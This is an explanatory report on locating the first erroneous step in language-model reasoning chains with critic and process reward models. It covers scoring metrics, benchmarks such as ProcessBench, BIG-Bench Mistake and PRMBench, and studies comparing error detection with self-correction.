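# Locating the first erroneous step in reasoning chains with critic models and process reward models

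## What it means to locate the first error in a chain of reasoning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually write out their working on a hard problem before they give an answer. This written solution, called a reasoning chain, is a sequence of steps, each building on the problem and the steps before it. A chain can read well and still contain a false step. Locating the first error means identifying the earliest step that is wrong, or reporting that none is. Researchers have studied the task mostly in mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a step is right, but the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) also lists versions for logic, physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and code.

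A step is usually a line or a short paragraph, and where one ends is a matter of convention. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treated every new line as a step, while *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) split solutions into paragraphs. The answer to the task is the position of the first wrong step in the chain, so merging two paragraphs changes the number of every step after them.

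The first error is the earliest step that is false, does not follow, or lacks a justification the solution needs. Research groups define errors slightly differently. Zheng and colleagues told annotators to look for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first "major mistake", which could be a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution, even if the step itself was true. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave labellers a "neutral" option for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful, which let the researchers put off deciding whether to count those steps as errors.

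The author model is the language model that wrote the chain under review. A critic model is a language model that reads the chain and writes a judgement of it, either by prompting alone or after training. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a chain, while an outcome reward model scores a whole solution, usually by whether its final answer is right. The two reward models differ in their training labels. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments at DeepMind, every step of a solution got the same outcome label, which recorded whether the final answer matched the reference, while each step's process label recorded whether all steps up to and including that one were correct.

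### A worked example

One problem in ProcessBench, a test set of 3,400 solutions from Alibaba's Qwen team, asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote a solution in five steps, which the test set numbers from 0:

- **Step 0.** Cosine repeats every 360°, so cos θ = cos(θ + 360°k) for any integer k.
- **Step 1.** 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
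- **Step 2.** Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- **Step 3.** Cosine is an even function, meaning cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- **Step 4.** Hence n = 28.

Steps 0 and 1 are correct. Step 2 starts from a true fact, that cosine is symmetric about 180°, but derives the wrong formula from it. The symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ). The solution uses 180° instead of 360°, which flips the sign because cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. Numerically, cos 208° is about −0.883, while cos(180° − 208°) = cos(−28°) is about +0.883. The correct step is cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°, so n = 152. The annotators labeled step 2 as the first error.

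The error is easy to miss because the sentence about symmetry is true, the formula resembles several real identities, and everything after it is tidy.

### Why the task stops at the first error

Step 3 shows why it is hard to label steps after the first error. The equation cos(−28°) = cos 28° is true and follows from a real rule, but it doesn't help solve this problem because cos(−28°) is not the quantity in question. Two careful annotators could therefore disagree about whether step 3 is correct. Zheng and colleagues give this ambiguity as their reason for asking only about the earliest error.

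*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that after a wrong step, a solver can reach wrong numbers by a correct process or right numbers by a wrong one. In the cosine chain, a second sign error in step 3, cos(−28°) = −cos 28°, would have cancelled the first, and the chain could have ended at 152. It is unclear what label step 3 should get in that case. Step 2 would keep its label, even though the chain would now pass a check of its final answer.

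A cleaner way to put this is to label the chain so far instead of the individual step. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, define y<sub>t</sub> as 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. Adding steps to a flawed beginning cannot repair it under this definition, so

y<sub>t+1</sub> ≥ y<sub>t</sub>.

For the cosine chain the labels run 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. They change once, at the first error, and so a model that classifies every beginning of a chain correctly has also located the error. (Jia and colleagues set aside chains in which the author model goes back and corrects itself, where the definition needs more work.)

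Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, likewise supervised their PRM only up to the first incorrect step, partly to limit labeling work. Without an answer key, a person checking whether a solution is correct has to look for a mistake and can stop at the first one. Recording its position adds little work. However, the task ignores any later, independent mistake, so a critic could score perfectly without finding every error the author model needs to fix.

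The first error is also not always the first *visible* error. In the cosine chain, a reader might notice nothing until step 4, then try 28 on a calculator and find that the signs disagree, even though the error came from step 2. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that step-by-step checkers are prone to confusing the two. Such a checker tests whether the problem and the accepted earlier steps support each step, and reports the first step that fails. An unwarranted assumption can look harmless when it first appears and cause a contradiction three steps later, in which case the checker reports the wrong step. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second test, whether each step gives a valid basis for the next one, and then search among the candidate steps for the most likely source of the error.

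### The formal task and its score

Zheng and colleagues state the task as follows. Given a problem P and a solution S = (s<sub>0</sub>, …, s<sub>T−1</sub>) of T steps, output an index

i ∈ {−1, 0, 1, …, T − 1},

where i = −1 means that every step is correct and any other value means that the earliest error is in step s<sub>i</sub>. Numbering is not uniform across papers. Wang and colleagues count from 1, which would make the cosine label 3.

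A critic model can write the index at the end of its review. A PRM needs a rule to turn its step scores into an index, usually by taking the first step whose score falls below a threshold, or −1 if none does. The format therefore suits both kinds of system, which helps explain why it has lasted. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) still treats ProcessBench as "the most direct evaluation protocol" for a PRM.

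Scoring starts from two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed chains for which the output is exactly the labelled step, and b the share of sound chains for which the output is −1. Location F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

This differs from the standard F1 score, which combines precision and recall. EvalScope's *process bench*, a documentation page for evaluation software, lists accuracy "on detecting error locations" among its metrics for flawed chains, so a critic that rejects the cosine chain but wrongly names step 3 gets no credit for it.

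Plain accuracy, the share of all chains judged correctly, is simpler but depends heavily on the proportion of sound to flawed chains. Suppose a test set has 90 sound chains and 10 flawed ones. A critic that accepts every chain reaches 90% plain accuracy without finding any errors. Its location F1 is 0 because its accuracy on flawed chains, a, is 0. A critic that is right on 80% of flawed chains and 60% of sound ones has a plain accuracy of 62% on this test set and 78% if the proportions are reversed. Its location F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / 1.4, or 68.6%, in both cases.

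The problem arises with real models too. The easiest part of ProcessBench takes its problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, and has 207 chains with errors and 193 without. The table gives Zheng and colleagues' results for three models from 2024, alongside those of a hypothetical critic that accepts every chain. Plain accuracy follows from their percentages and the chain counts.

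| Critic | Flawed chains, exact step named | Sound chains accepted | Plain accuracy | Location F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 48.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 7.7% | 100% | 52.3% | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.6% | 33.2% | 37.0% | 36.5 |
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 93.3% | 93.2 |

The Coder model has clearly higher plain accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although it located only 16 of the 207 errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the higher location F1. Neither model is much use as a critic, because the Coder model accepts nearly every chain and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rejects two out of three sound ones. These failures are easier to see from the two accuracies than from any single number.

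Training a critic with right-or-wrong scoring creates a similar bias towards accepting chains. According to *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025), a 0-or-1 reward leads a critic to over-predict "correct", because full reward is easier to get on sound chains, where there is no error to locate. The paper proposes a graded reward that gives partial credit for rejecting a flawed chain and more for locating the error.

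In this report, a miss is a flawed chain or step that the critic accepts, and a false alarm is a sound one that it rejects. The more common terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing in this field because papers differ on which outcome counts as positive. Jia and colleagues call a chain positive if it contains an error. Lightman and colleagues use "false positives" for solutions that pass an answer check despite bad reasoning, which would be false negatives under Jia and colleagues' convention.

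A critic fails on a flawed chain if it either accepts the chain or names the wrong step, so location F1 does not translate directly into a miss rate. In the cosine chain, a critic that names step 3 has missed the error in step 2, and one that names step 1 has raised a false alarm about a sound step, but both have correctly rejected the chain. A low score on flawed chains can therefore understate how well a critic filters out bad solutions.

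### Why a named step helps oversight

People who supervise AI systems increasingly have to judge work that they could not easily have done themselves, and a fluent wrong argument can win their approval. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss puzzles in science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. The researchers chose puzzles that people find hard, so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When participants never learned the right answers, an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an assistant that was always right.

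People miss many errors even when they can read the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI-written chain about a moral judgement of an image and a short text, and were asked whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported an error in 69% of chains with a planted contradiction but in only 39% of those with a missing premise or inference. A confident tone lowered detection further and left trust roughly unchanged. Moral questions were a deliberately hard setting, and detection rates could well be higher in mathematics. Language models that act as judges have a related weakness. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), inserting true statements that broke up the flow of a chain made nearly all the judge models more likely to reject the answer, which suggests that they had accepted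 some answers partly because the reasoning flowed smoothly.

Naming the erroneous step gives the supervisor something specific to check. A reader who is told that the error in the cosine solution is in step 2 can test one angle instead of going through all five steps. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Zheng and colleagues prompted as a critic, put θ = 30° into the formula, found that cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs, and answered that the first error was in step 2. Anyone can repeat this test in a few seconds, whether or not they trust the critic. People can also locate some errors themselves if the layout helps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants named the exact wrong step 66.1% of the time when they read a plain chain and 85.2% of the time with an interactive format.

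However, the step number helps people catch only the critic's false alarms, not its misses. A person can read the flagged step and overrule the critic, but when the critic misses an error it returns −1, and checking that answer means rereading the whole chain.

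## Finding an error compared with correcting it

A critic that identifies the wrong step helps a person check a reasoning chain, and it might also help the model that wrote the chain repair it. The experiments support only a narrower version of the claim, dating back to 2023, that language models can fix a mistake once they are told where it is but struggle to find it.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

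The problem first showed up in self-correction, where a model reviews its own answer and tries to improve it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted a model for an answer, then for a review of that answer, and then for a new answer based on the review. They ran up to two rounds on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and the multiple-choice questions of CommonSenseQA. In one version, they checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as it was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

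| Model and test | First answer | Review, stopped by the answer key | Two rounds of review, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key makes the test much easier, because the model can never replace a right answer with a wrong one. With multiple-choice questions, each rejection also rules out an option. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati point out in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) that even a simple program can solve a question with n options after at most n − 1 rejections, by never repeating an answer.

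When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K without the answer key, it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. They also found that extra attempts explained some of the gains that other groups had credited to criticism. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, using nine responses in all, reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

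This experiment measured the whole loop at once, so it could not show whether the models failed at noticing, locating or repairing a mistake.

### BIG-Bench Mistake

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They had PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, solve problems from five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, and "Dyck languages" (closing a sequence of brackets in the right order). The model wrote one step at a time, so the boundaries between steps were clear. The dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 chains, 986 for the bracket task and 300 for each of the others.

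In one sorting chain, the words are *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity*. Step 4 gives the order as *credulity*, *phone*, *ponderosa*, leaving out *hypochlorite*. Step 5 puts the word back and gives the right answer. The label marks step 4 as the first mistake.

For the four smaller tasks, at least three annotators without special expertise went through each chain and stopped at the first wrong step. A majority vote settled disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.979 and 0.998. For the bracket task, a program compared most steps with the correct ones. The researchers picked tasks in which mistakes would be unambiguous, so annotators should agree more on them than on, say, a proof.

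Labels can be incomplete even when annotators agree almost perfectly. In the arithmetic set, 255 chains have a wrong final answer but only 238 have a labeled mistake, so at least 17 reach a wrong answer through steps that the annotators accepted. One possible reason is that every arithmetic chain began with a faulty step copied from the examples in the prompt, and the researchers removed that step before annotation.

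Tyen and colleagues then asked five models to find the mistakes, with three worked examples in each prompt. They tried three formats:

- **Whole chain.** The model reads everything and outputs the number of the first wrong step, or "No" if there is none.
- **Step by step.** The model sees the chain up to one step and says whether that step is correct. The first "No" gives the location.
- **Step by step with reasoning.** The same, except that the model writes out its checking before each verdict.

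GPT-4 did best, with an average accuracy over the five tasks of 39.80%, 52.87% and 43.40% in the three formats. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 Unicorn stayed below 25% in every format they were tested in. Accuracy also varied widely by task and format. With reasoning at each step, GPT-4 scored 90.67% on the shuffled-object task but only 10.33% on logical deduction, where it scored 67.67% without the reasoning. A single figure for "ability to find mistakes" therefore depends heavily on the prompt, which this report discusses later.

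More checking also produced more false alarms. On the bracket task, GPT-4 accepted 98.41% of sound chains when it read the whole chain, 78.57% when it judged each step and 13.79% when it reasoned about each step. Its accuracy on flawed chains in the same three formats was 7.37%, 40.81% and 43.91%. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra call gives the model another chance to flag an error by mistake. This is consistent with the length of the bracket chains, which average 24.5 steps. If false alarms were independent, a rate of about 1% per step would produce the 78.57% acceptance rate, and a rate of about 8% would produce the 13.79%. The false alarms barely lower overall accuracy because the dataset contains so few sound chains, with only six among the 300 for logical deduction.

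Detecting that a chain contained a mistake was easier than locating it. Tyen and colleagues treated any reported mistake as a prediction that the final answer was wrong, and compared the result with a baseline that calls every answer wrong. They judged this a poor way to check answers overall, but GPT-4 in the step-by-step format beat the baseline on four of the five tasks, including arithmetic, where the margin was less than one point.

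### Backtracking from a known mistake

To test correction alone, the researchers supplied the true location from the labels. PaLM 2 Unicorn repaired its own chains by a procedure called backtracking:

1. The model writes a chain at temperature 0, a setting that makes it choose the likeliest continuation each time.
2. The researchers look up the first mistake. If there is none, they leave the chain alone.
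3. Otherwise they cut the chain just before the mistaken step and have the model write that step again at temperature 1, which adds randomness. The prompt stays the same.
4. If the new step is identical to the old one, the model tries again, up to eight times.
5. With the new step in place, the model writes the rest of the chain at temperature 0.

As a baseline, Tyen and colleagues ran the same procedure from randomly chosen locations. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right and the share of right answers that became wrong. The break-even columns are calculated from those figures.

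| Task | True location: fixed / lost | Random location: fixed / lost | Break-even, true | Break-even, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.53% / 11.11% | 11.76% / 15.56% | 68% | 43% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.92% / 6.67% | 20.39% / 6.67% | 87% | 75% |
| Logical deduction | 36.86% / 11.43% | 21.57% / 13.33% | 76% | 62% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.04% / 0% | 10.59% / 8.89% | 100% | 54% |
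| Brackets | 18.06% / 6.82% | 5.16% / 15.91% | 73% | 24% |

Backtracking can lose a right answer even when the error is located correctly, because some chains reach the right answer despite a mistake. In the word-sorting chain above, the mistake in step 4 did not affect the answer, but backtracking would discard everything from that step on and could lead to a wrong answer.

Whether backtracking pays therefore depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let p be the initial accuracy, g the share of wrong answers fixed and l the share of right answers lost. The new accuracy is

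p + (1 − p)g − pl,

which is higher than p only if

p < g / (g + l).

For shuffled objects, the break-even accuracy is 0.4392 / (0.4392 + 0.0667), or about 87%. A model that starts at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would drop to 92.8%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, backtracking from perfectly known error locations would lower accuracy on every task except arithmetic.

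These thresholds are rough. The 6.67% loss for shuffled objects is three chains out of 45. If it had been one chain, the break-even threshold would be 95%, and if it had been six, 77%. The formula also assumes that g and l stay the same as a model improves, which is doubtful, since a stronger model makes different mistakes.

### How accurate a critic would need to be

Nobody has the true error locations outside an experiment, so Tyen and colleagues simulated imperfect critics. A critic with 70% accuracy, for instance, gave the true location 70% of the time and otherwise a wrong one, drawn to match the dataset's distribution of locations. The losses on answers that were originally right leveled off when the critic's accuracy was about 65%. For most tasks, the gains on originally wrong answers exceeded those losses once the critic's accuracy reached 60 to 70%. GPT-4's best average accuracy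 at locating errors was 52.87%, which is below that range.

The 60 to 70% figure is a loose guide because comparing the share fixed with the share lost treats right and wrong answers as equally common, which is true only for a model that starts at 50% accuracy. Even with random locations, the share fixed exceeds the share lost on three of the five tasks, as the last column of the table shows. A model that starts at 80% would need a much better critic, and on three tasks no critic would be good enough.

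The researchers also trained a critic from PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, using the labels for four tasks and testing it on the fifth. It matched 33.57% of the labels on the bracket task, against 10.98% for Unicorn when prompted with the whole chain. It also did better on word sorting, shuffled objects and arithmetic, but scored only 6.00% on logical deduction. The whole-chain prompt is a weak baseline, however. Compared with Unicorn's best format for each task, the small model did better on three tasks but clearly worse on shuffled objects (37.67% against 55.67%) and logical deduction (6.00% against 38.00%). The result suggests that some skill at finding mistakes carries over between tasks, but the trained model stayed well short of the threshold the researchers had set.

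### Correction or just another attempt

In backtracking, the model "corrects" an error only by continuing from the correct steps before it, while the procedure forces the next step to differ from the old one. The model does not explain its mistake, or even learn that it made one. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, call the result "perhaps unsurprising" because continuing from a correct beginning takes the same abilities as writing the solution from the start.

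Even when given the error's true location, PaLM 2 Unicorn failed to correct between 56% and 82% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. On the shuffled objects task, finding errors even looks easier than correcting them. Unicorn identified the exact mistake in 56.92% of flawed chains when it reasoned about each step, but corrected only 43.92% of wrong answers when the researchers supplied the location. The first percentage counts exact steps and the second counts final answers, so comparing them is weak evidence about whether finding or correcting is easier, and the paper's title relies on the same kind of comparison.

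Part of the gain comes from trying again. On wrong answers, random locations achieved between 29% and 59% of the improvement that true locations did. Some random locations will have matched the first erroneous step or fallen earlier, and in either case the steps before the location are correct. Restarting from step 1 would have been a more informative baseline, because it would show how much the location adds to a fresh attempt.

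Stechly and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 on puzzles whose solutions a program can check. The program stopped the loop at the first valid answer. After a wrong answer, GPT-4 got one of three kinds of feedback, depending on the condition: none, a statement that the answer was wrong, or the first error. In graph coloring, where neighboring points must have different colors, GPT-4 solved 16% of the puzzles with one answer. It solved 38% when told only that it was wrong, 37% when shown the first error, and 40% with 15 fresh attempts and no feedback. Most of the benefit evidently came from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognize a valid one.

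Blocksworld, a planning problem about moving blocks, was an exception. GPT-4 solved 87% when the first error was pointed out, compared with 60% when told only that its plan was wrong and 68% with 15 fresh attempts. The actions in a plan depend on one another, so the first action that fails is the closest equivalent in these experiments to the first wrong step in a reasoning chain. But this can't fully explain the result, because in a version of the same problem with disguised names, pointing out the first error gave 8%, no better than the 9% from fresh attempts. Perhaps knowing the error's location helps only when the model understands the problem well enough to use it.

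Locating the first error also helps only if the steps before it are worth keeping. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failures of a weak model with an average accuracy of 27.8%. Only 32.9% of the failures contained a false equation that a checker could locate, and about half of those had it in the first step. At most 16% of the failures therefore had correct steps before the first error. Telling the model what was wrong led to the right answer in 18.5% of failures, compared with 15.1% for a plain retry.

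Wrong error locations can make correction worse. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models their own incorrect solutions to harder GSM8K problems and asked them to check and correct the work, with or without a hint, generated by the model itself, about where the error was. With hints, the share of errors fixed fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li says that hints hurt all three models, but in the paper's own results DeepSeek-Chat improved from 5 fixes to 8 out of 30, which is too few cases to draw a conclusion about that model. The drops for the other two models are substantial, and inaccurate locations are the most likely cause, although Li did not test hints that gave the true location.

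### Finding the error with the solution in hand

Models may be poor at finding errors because they cannot solve the problem and so have nothing to compare the chain with. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested this explanation in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* by giving models a correct solution. They asked six models to identify the first wrong step in 1,002 flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 to harder problems from PRM800K, the step-labeled dataset of Lightman and colleagues. Each model saw the problem and the flawed solution either alone, with a correct reference solution, or with a corrected draft. The model wrote this draft beforehand by revising the flawed solution with the reference in view, keeping the original method and changing only what was necessary.

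| Model | Grade school: none / reference / draft | Harder: none / reference / draft |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% / 49.5% / 61.3% | 19.6% / 24.1% / 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% / 62.4% / 64.8% | 24.1% / 39.5% / 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% / 63.6% / 64.6% | 39.3% / 43.7% / 49.4% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% / 64.1% / 63.7% | 42.5% / 49.7% / 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0% / 30.4% / 19.1% | 21.9% / 28.5% / 21.5% |

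Seeing the reference solution usually helped models locate errors, but even then the best model misplaced more than a third of the errors in grade-school problems. Inability to solve the problems did not explain why models missed errors. Llama 3.1 405B could solve 92.2% of the grade-school problems but located only 49.9% of the errors without the reference solution. Across models and prompts, solving a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in a solution to it.

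The difficulty seems to be in matching two solutions that take different approaches. In one example, the flawed solution takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference takes three steps and never uses x. A corrected draft follows the same approach as the flawed solution, so the first difference between them is easier to find. GPT-4o and the Llama models did better with the corrected draft than with the reference, and Llama 3 70B gained the most. LearnLM, which Google had tuned for tutoring, did little better with the draft than with the reference.

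This method corrects the solution first and then uses the correction to locate the error, which reverses the order in the 2023 claim. It fails when the correction is wrong. Qwen2.5-Math, a model tuned for solving problems, often left the first error in its draft and added new false steps later to reach the known answer. In a hand-checked sample, 69.6% of its drafts were correct, compared with over 93% for most of the other models. In the example that Srivatsa and colleagues analyzed, Qwen could solve the underlying problem, including the step it failed to correct. So a model that can solve a problem may still be unable to correct someone else's attempt at it.

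The experiment is a limited test of critics because every solution was flawed, so it could not measure false alarms on correct ones. It also provided a full reference solution, and a supervisor who already has one rarely needs a critic.

A reference *answer* is more often available, but it helps less. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looked at 24 chains that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Giving the answer to a monitoring model did not help it find the errors, because the chain's own answer matched. Most of these errors were fairly harmless. Eight were in exploratory passages or were later repaired by the author model, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the conclusion. The main argument failed in only two chains.

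### How much of the gap remains

The general claim that models cannot find errors is out of date. In the ProcessBench results above, o1-mini identified the exact erroneous step in 88.9% of flawed grade-school chains, far more than any 2023 model managed on most of the BIG-Bench Mistake tasks. Progress was slower on the BIG-Bench Mistake tasks themselves. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) took an older test on which leading models scored above 90% and replaced each task with a harder one. They replaced the bracket task with finding the first mistake in a chain from BIG-Bench Mistake. They kept a task only if two Gemini models, one of them a reasoning model, both scored below 70%. In early 2025, a model trained to reason at length therefore still failed on more than 30% of these chains. Both Gemini models are now several generations old.

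Samanta and colleagues at Meta conducted the closest recent study of finding and correcting errors together. They tested eight open models with between 3 and 120 billion parameters, including OpenAI's two GPT-OSS reasoning models. None was specially trained to locate errors. Each model wrote its solution one separate step at a time. If the answer was wrong, the model identified its own first mistake, went back to the step before it and continued from there. This is backtracking that uses the model's own estimate of where the error is instead of the true location.

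Having models divide their reasoning into steps, locate the error and retry from before it raised accuracy by 20 to 40% over ordinary reasoning chains when the answer key decided which chains needed repair. In 60 to 80% of cases, the models went back far enough to keep only correct steps. That fell to 30 to 45% when they had to quote the faulty passage from an ordinary, undivided chain. New attempts that kept only correct steps succeeded two to four times as often as attempts that kept the error, though some of that difference could come from easier problems having more obvious errors.

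The 60 to 80% isn't comparable with the scores in BIG-Bench Mistake, because naming a step that is too early counts as a success here and the reference locations came from three other language models, which agreed unanimously on only 51% of chains. Samanta and colleagues also say it remains unclear whether the method actually corrects errors or just resamples in a well-organized way. The same doubt applies to the 2023 result.

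The models' ability to judge whether a chain needed repair, which Huang and colleagues had identified as the weak point, did not improve. The models flagged 68.3% of wrong answers but also a third of the right ones. Repair then made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the wrong ones. Taking nine verdicts on each answer and attempting repair only when all nine were "incorrect" reduced these rates to 6.0% and 3.5%. A simple safeguard worked better: the system returned to the original answer if the model declared it wrong but could not find an error, or ran out of attempts. With this rule, the method corrected more answers than it made wrong.

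For these models, then, the larger obstacle was recognizing correct work and leaving it alone. We don't know whether this is also true of the strongest reasoning models. None of these studies gives such a model the true location of an error and compares its repairs with the same number of fresh attempts. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) still calls location "the binding constraint", but it cites Tyen and colleagues for that claim and reports no new measurement.

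Some researchers already use one strong model to both find and correct errors. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra receives failed chains from a student model, quotes each erroneous passage and writes a replacement. The prompt tells it that the chain is wrong, so it never has to decide whether there is an error, which was the decision that caused the most damage in Samanta and colleagues' experiments.

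## Building a test set with labelled errors

Testing a critic requires reasoning chains in which someone has already marked the first error. To build such a set, researchers choose the problems, the models that write the chains and the annotators, and these choices affect what a high score means. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had experts look for natural errors in chains written by twelve models. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to Olympiad problems from three leading models of 2025 and had annotators grade every step.

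| | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,400 chains | 6,216 chains, 83,456 step labels | 200 chains, 1,860 step labels |
| Problems | Grade school to Olympiad | Competition problems from PRM800K | Olympiads, mostly proofs |
| Source of the chains | 12 Qwen and Llama models | Correct solutions altered by GPT-4o | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Source of the labels | Doctoral-level experts | GPT-4o, with people checking 10% | 52 annotators, 35 with a graduate degree |
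| What the labels cover | First error only | Every step | Every step |

### Problems and author models

Zheng and colleagues took their problems from four public test sets: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. MATH has competition problems, and the last two sets go up to Olympiad level. The author models date from 2024 and have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The team picked 200 chains with right final answers and 200 with wrong ones from GSM8K, and 500 of each kind from each of the other three sets. They left the weaker author models out of the two hardest sets.

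A critic that saw a public problem and its answer in training can compare final answers instead of checking the steps. Pandit and colleagues therefore used 80 problems from recent competitions, and 78.5% of their chains are for open-ended problems, which have no short answer to match. The newest of the 80 problems became public in July 2025, so models trained since then may have seen them too.

The choice of author model matters because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. When the three author models in Hard2Verify also acted as critics, all of them caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author, more easily than errors by the other two. Every author model in ProcessBench is older and weaker than these three, so a critic's score on ProcessBench may overstate how well it would check current models.

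### Cutting a solution into steps

Zheng and colleagues found that models divide their text differently, with some chains breaking after every line and others putting several inferences into one long paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones, so that each paragraph would hold one complete reasoning step. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the chains, and the team dropped any chain whose final answer changed. The resulting chains average between five and nine steps, depending on the problem set.

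In Hard2Verify, the models divided their chains into steps as they wrote them. Pandit and colleagues then removed chains with a few long, dense steps. PRMBench keeps the short steps of PRM800K and averages 13.4 steps per chain.

Dividing a chain into shorter steps makes it harder to identify the first erroneous one. Step 2 of the cosine chain contains a true statement about symmetry, a false formula and an application of that formula. ProcessBench treats all three as one step, so a critic that blames the application still picks the right step, but it would be wrong if each were a separate step. Scores from tests with different step lengths are therefore hard to compare, even when the problems are equally difficult.

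### Natural and planted errors

Song and colleagues planted errors by asking GPT-4o to rewrite solutions whose steps human annotators had all marked correct, introducing a particular type of mistake into each. This method is cheap and labels every error from the start, and it let the researchers collect about 750 chains for each of eight error types. The types include contradictions between steps, missing conditions, and theorems that hold in other settings but not in this one. A ninth category consists of 165 correct chains that solve a problem in different ways.

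Two of the eight types, redundant steps and circular detours, together make up about a quarter of the test. Song and colleagues note that redundant steps do not affect correctness. Such steps are not errors under this report's definition, and a critic that looks only for false or unjustified steps will lose points for accepting them.

Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent checked 10% of the chains and judged just over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable. If that rate holds for the rest, nearly 500 chains contain a faulty alteration, and most of those are in the 90% that nobody checked.

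One of the paper's own examples shows how odd a planted error can be. The problem is to calculate

x = (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8).

The first six steps correctly reduce this to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8), and step 7 says that only the sines remain to be computed. GPT-4o then added a detour:

- **Step 8** proposes using the formula for the sum of two sines.
- **Steps 9 to 11** state the formula and apply it correctly.
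- **Steps 12 and 13** evaluate the result incorrectly and get √2.
- **Step 14** remarks that this doesn't help with the product.
- **Step 15** gives x = 1/8, which is the right answer.
- **Step 16** concludes that "the mistake didn't change the value of x".

The labels mark steps 8 to 15 as errors and step 16 as correct. But the first false calculation is in step 12, and the remark in step 14 is true. A critic that correctly found the first false statement would name step 12 and be marked wrong, because the first labelled error is step 8. The chain also includes a statement that it contains a mistake, which few natural chains with an unnoticed error would include.

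Planted errors also occur at different steps from natural ones. The first error in PRMBench comes at step 7.8 on average, while natural errors in ProcessBench are most common in steps 0 to 3 for the two easier problem sets and steps 1 to 5 for the harder two. *ProJudge* (2025), which covers several disciplines and includes some problems with images, shows a similar early peak. PRMBench's longer chains explain part of the difference.

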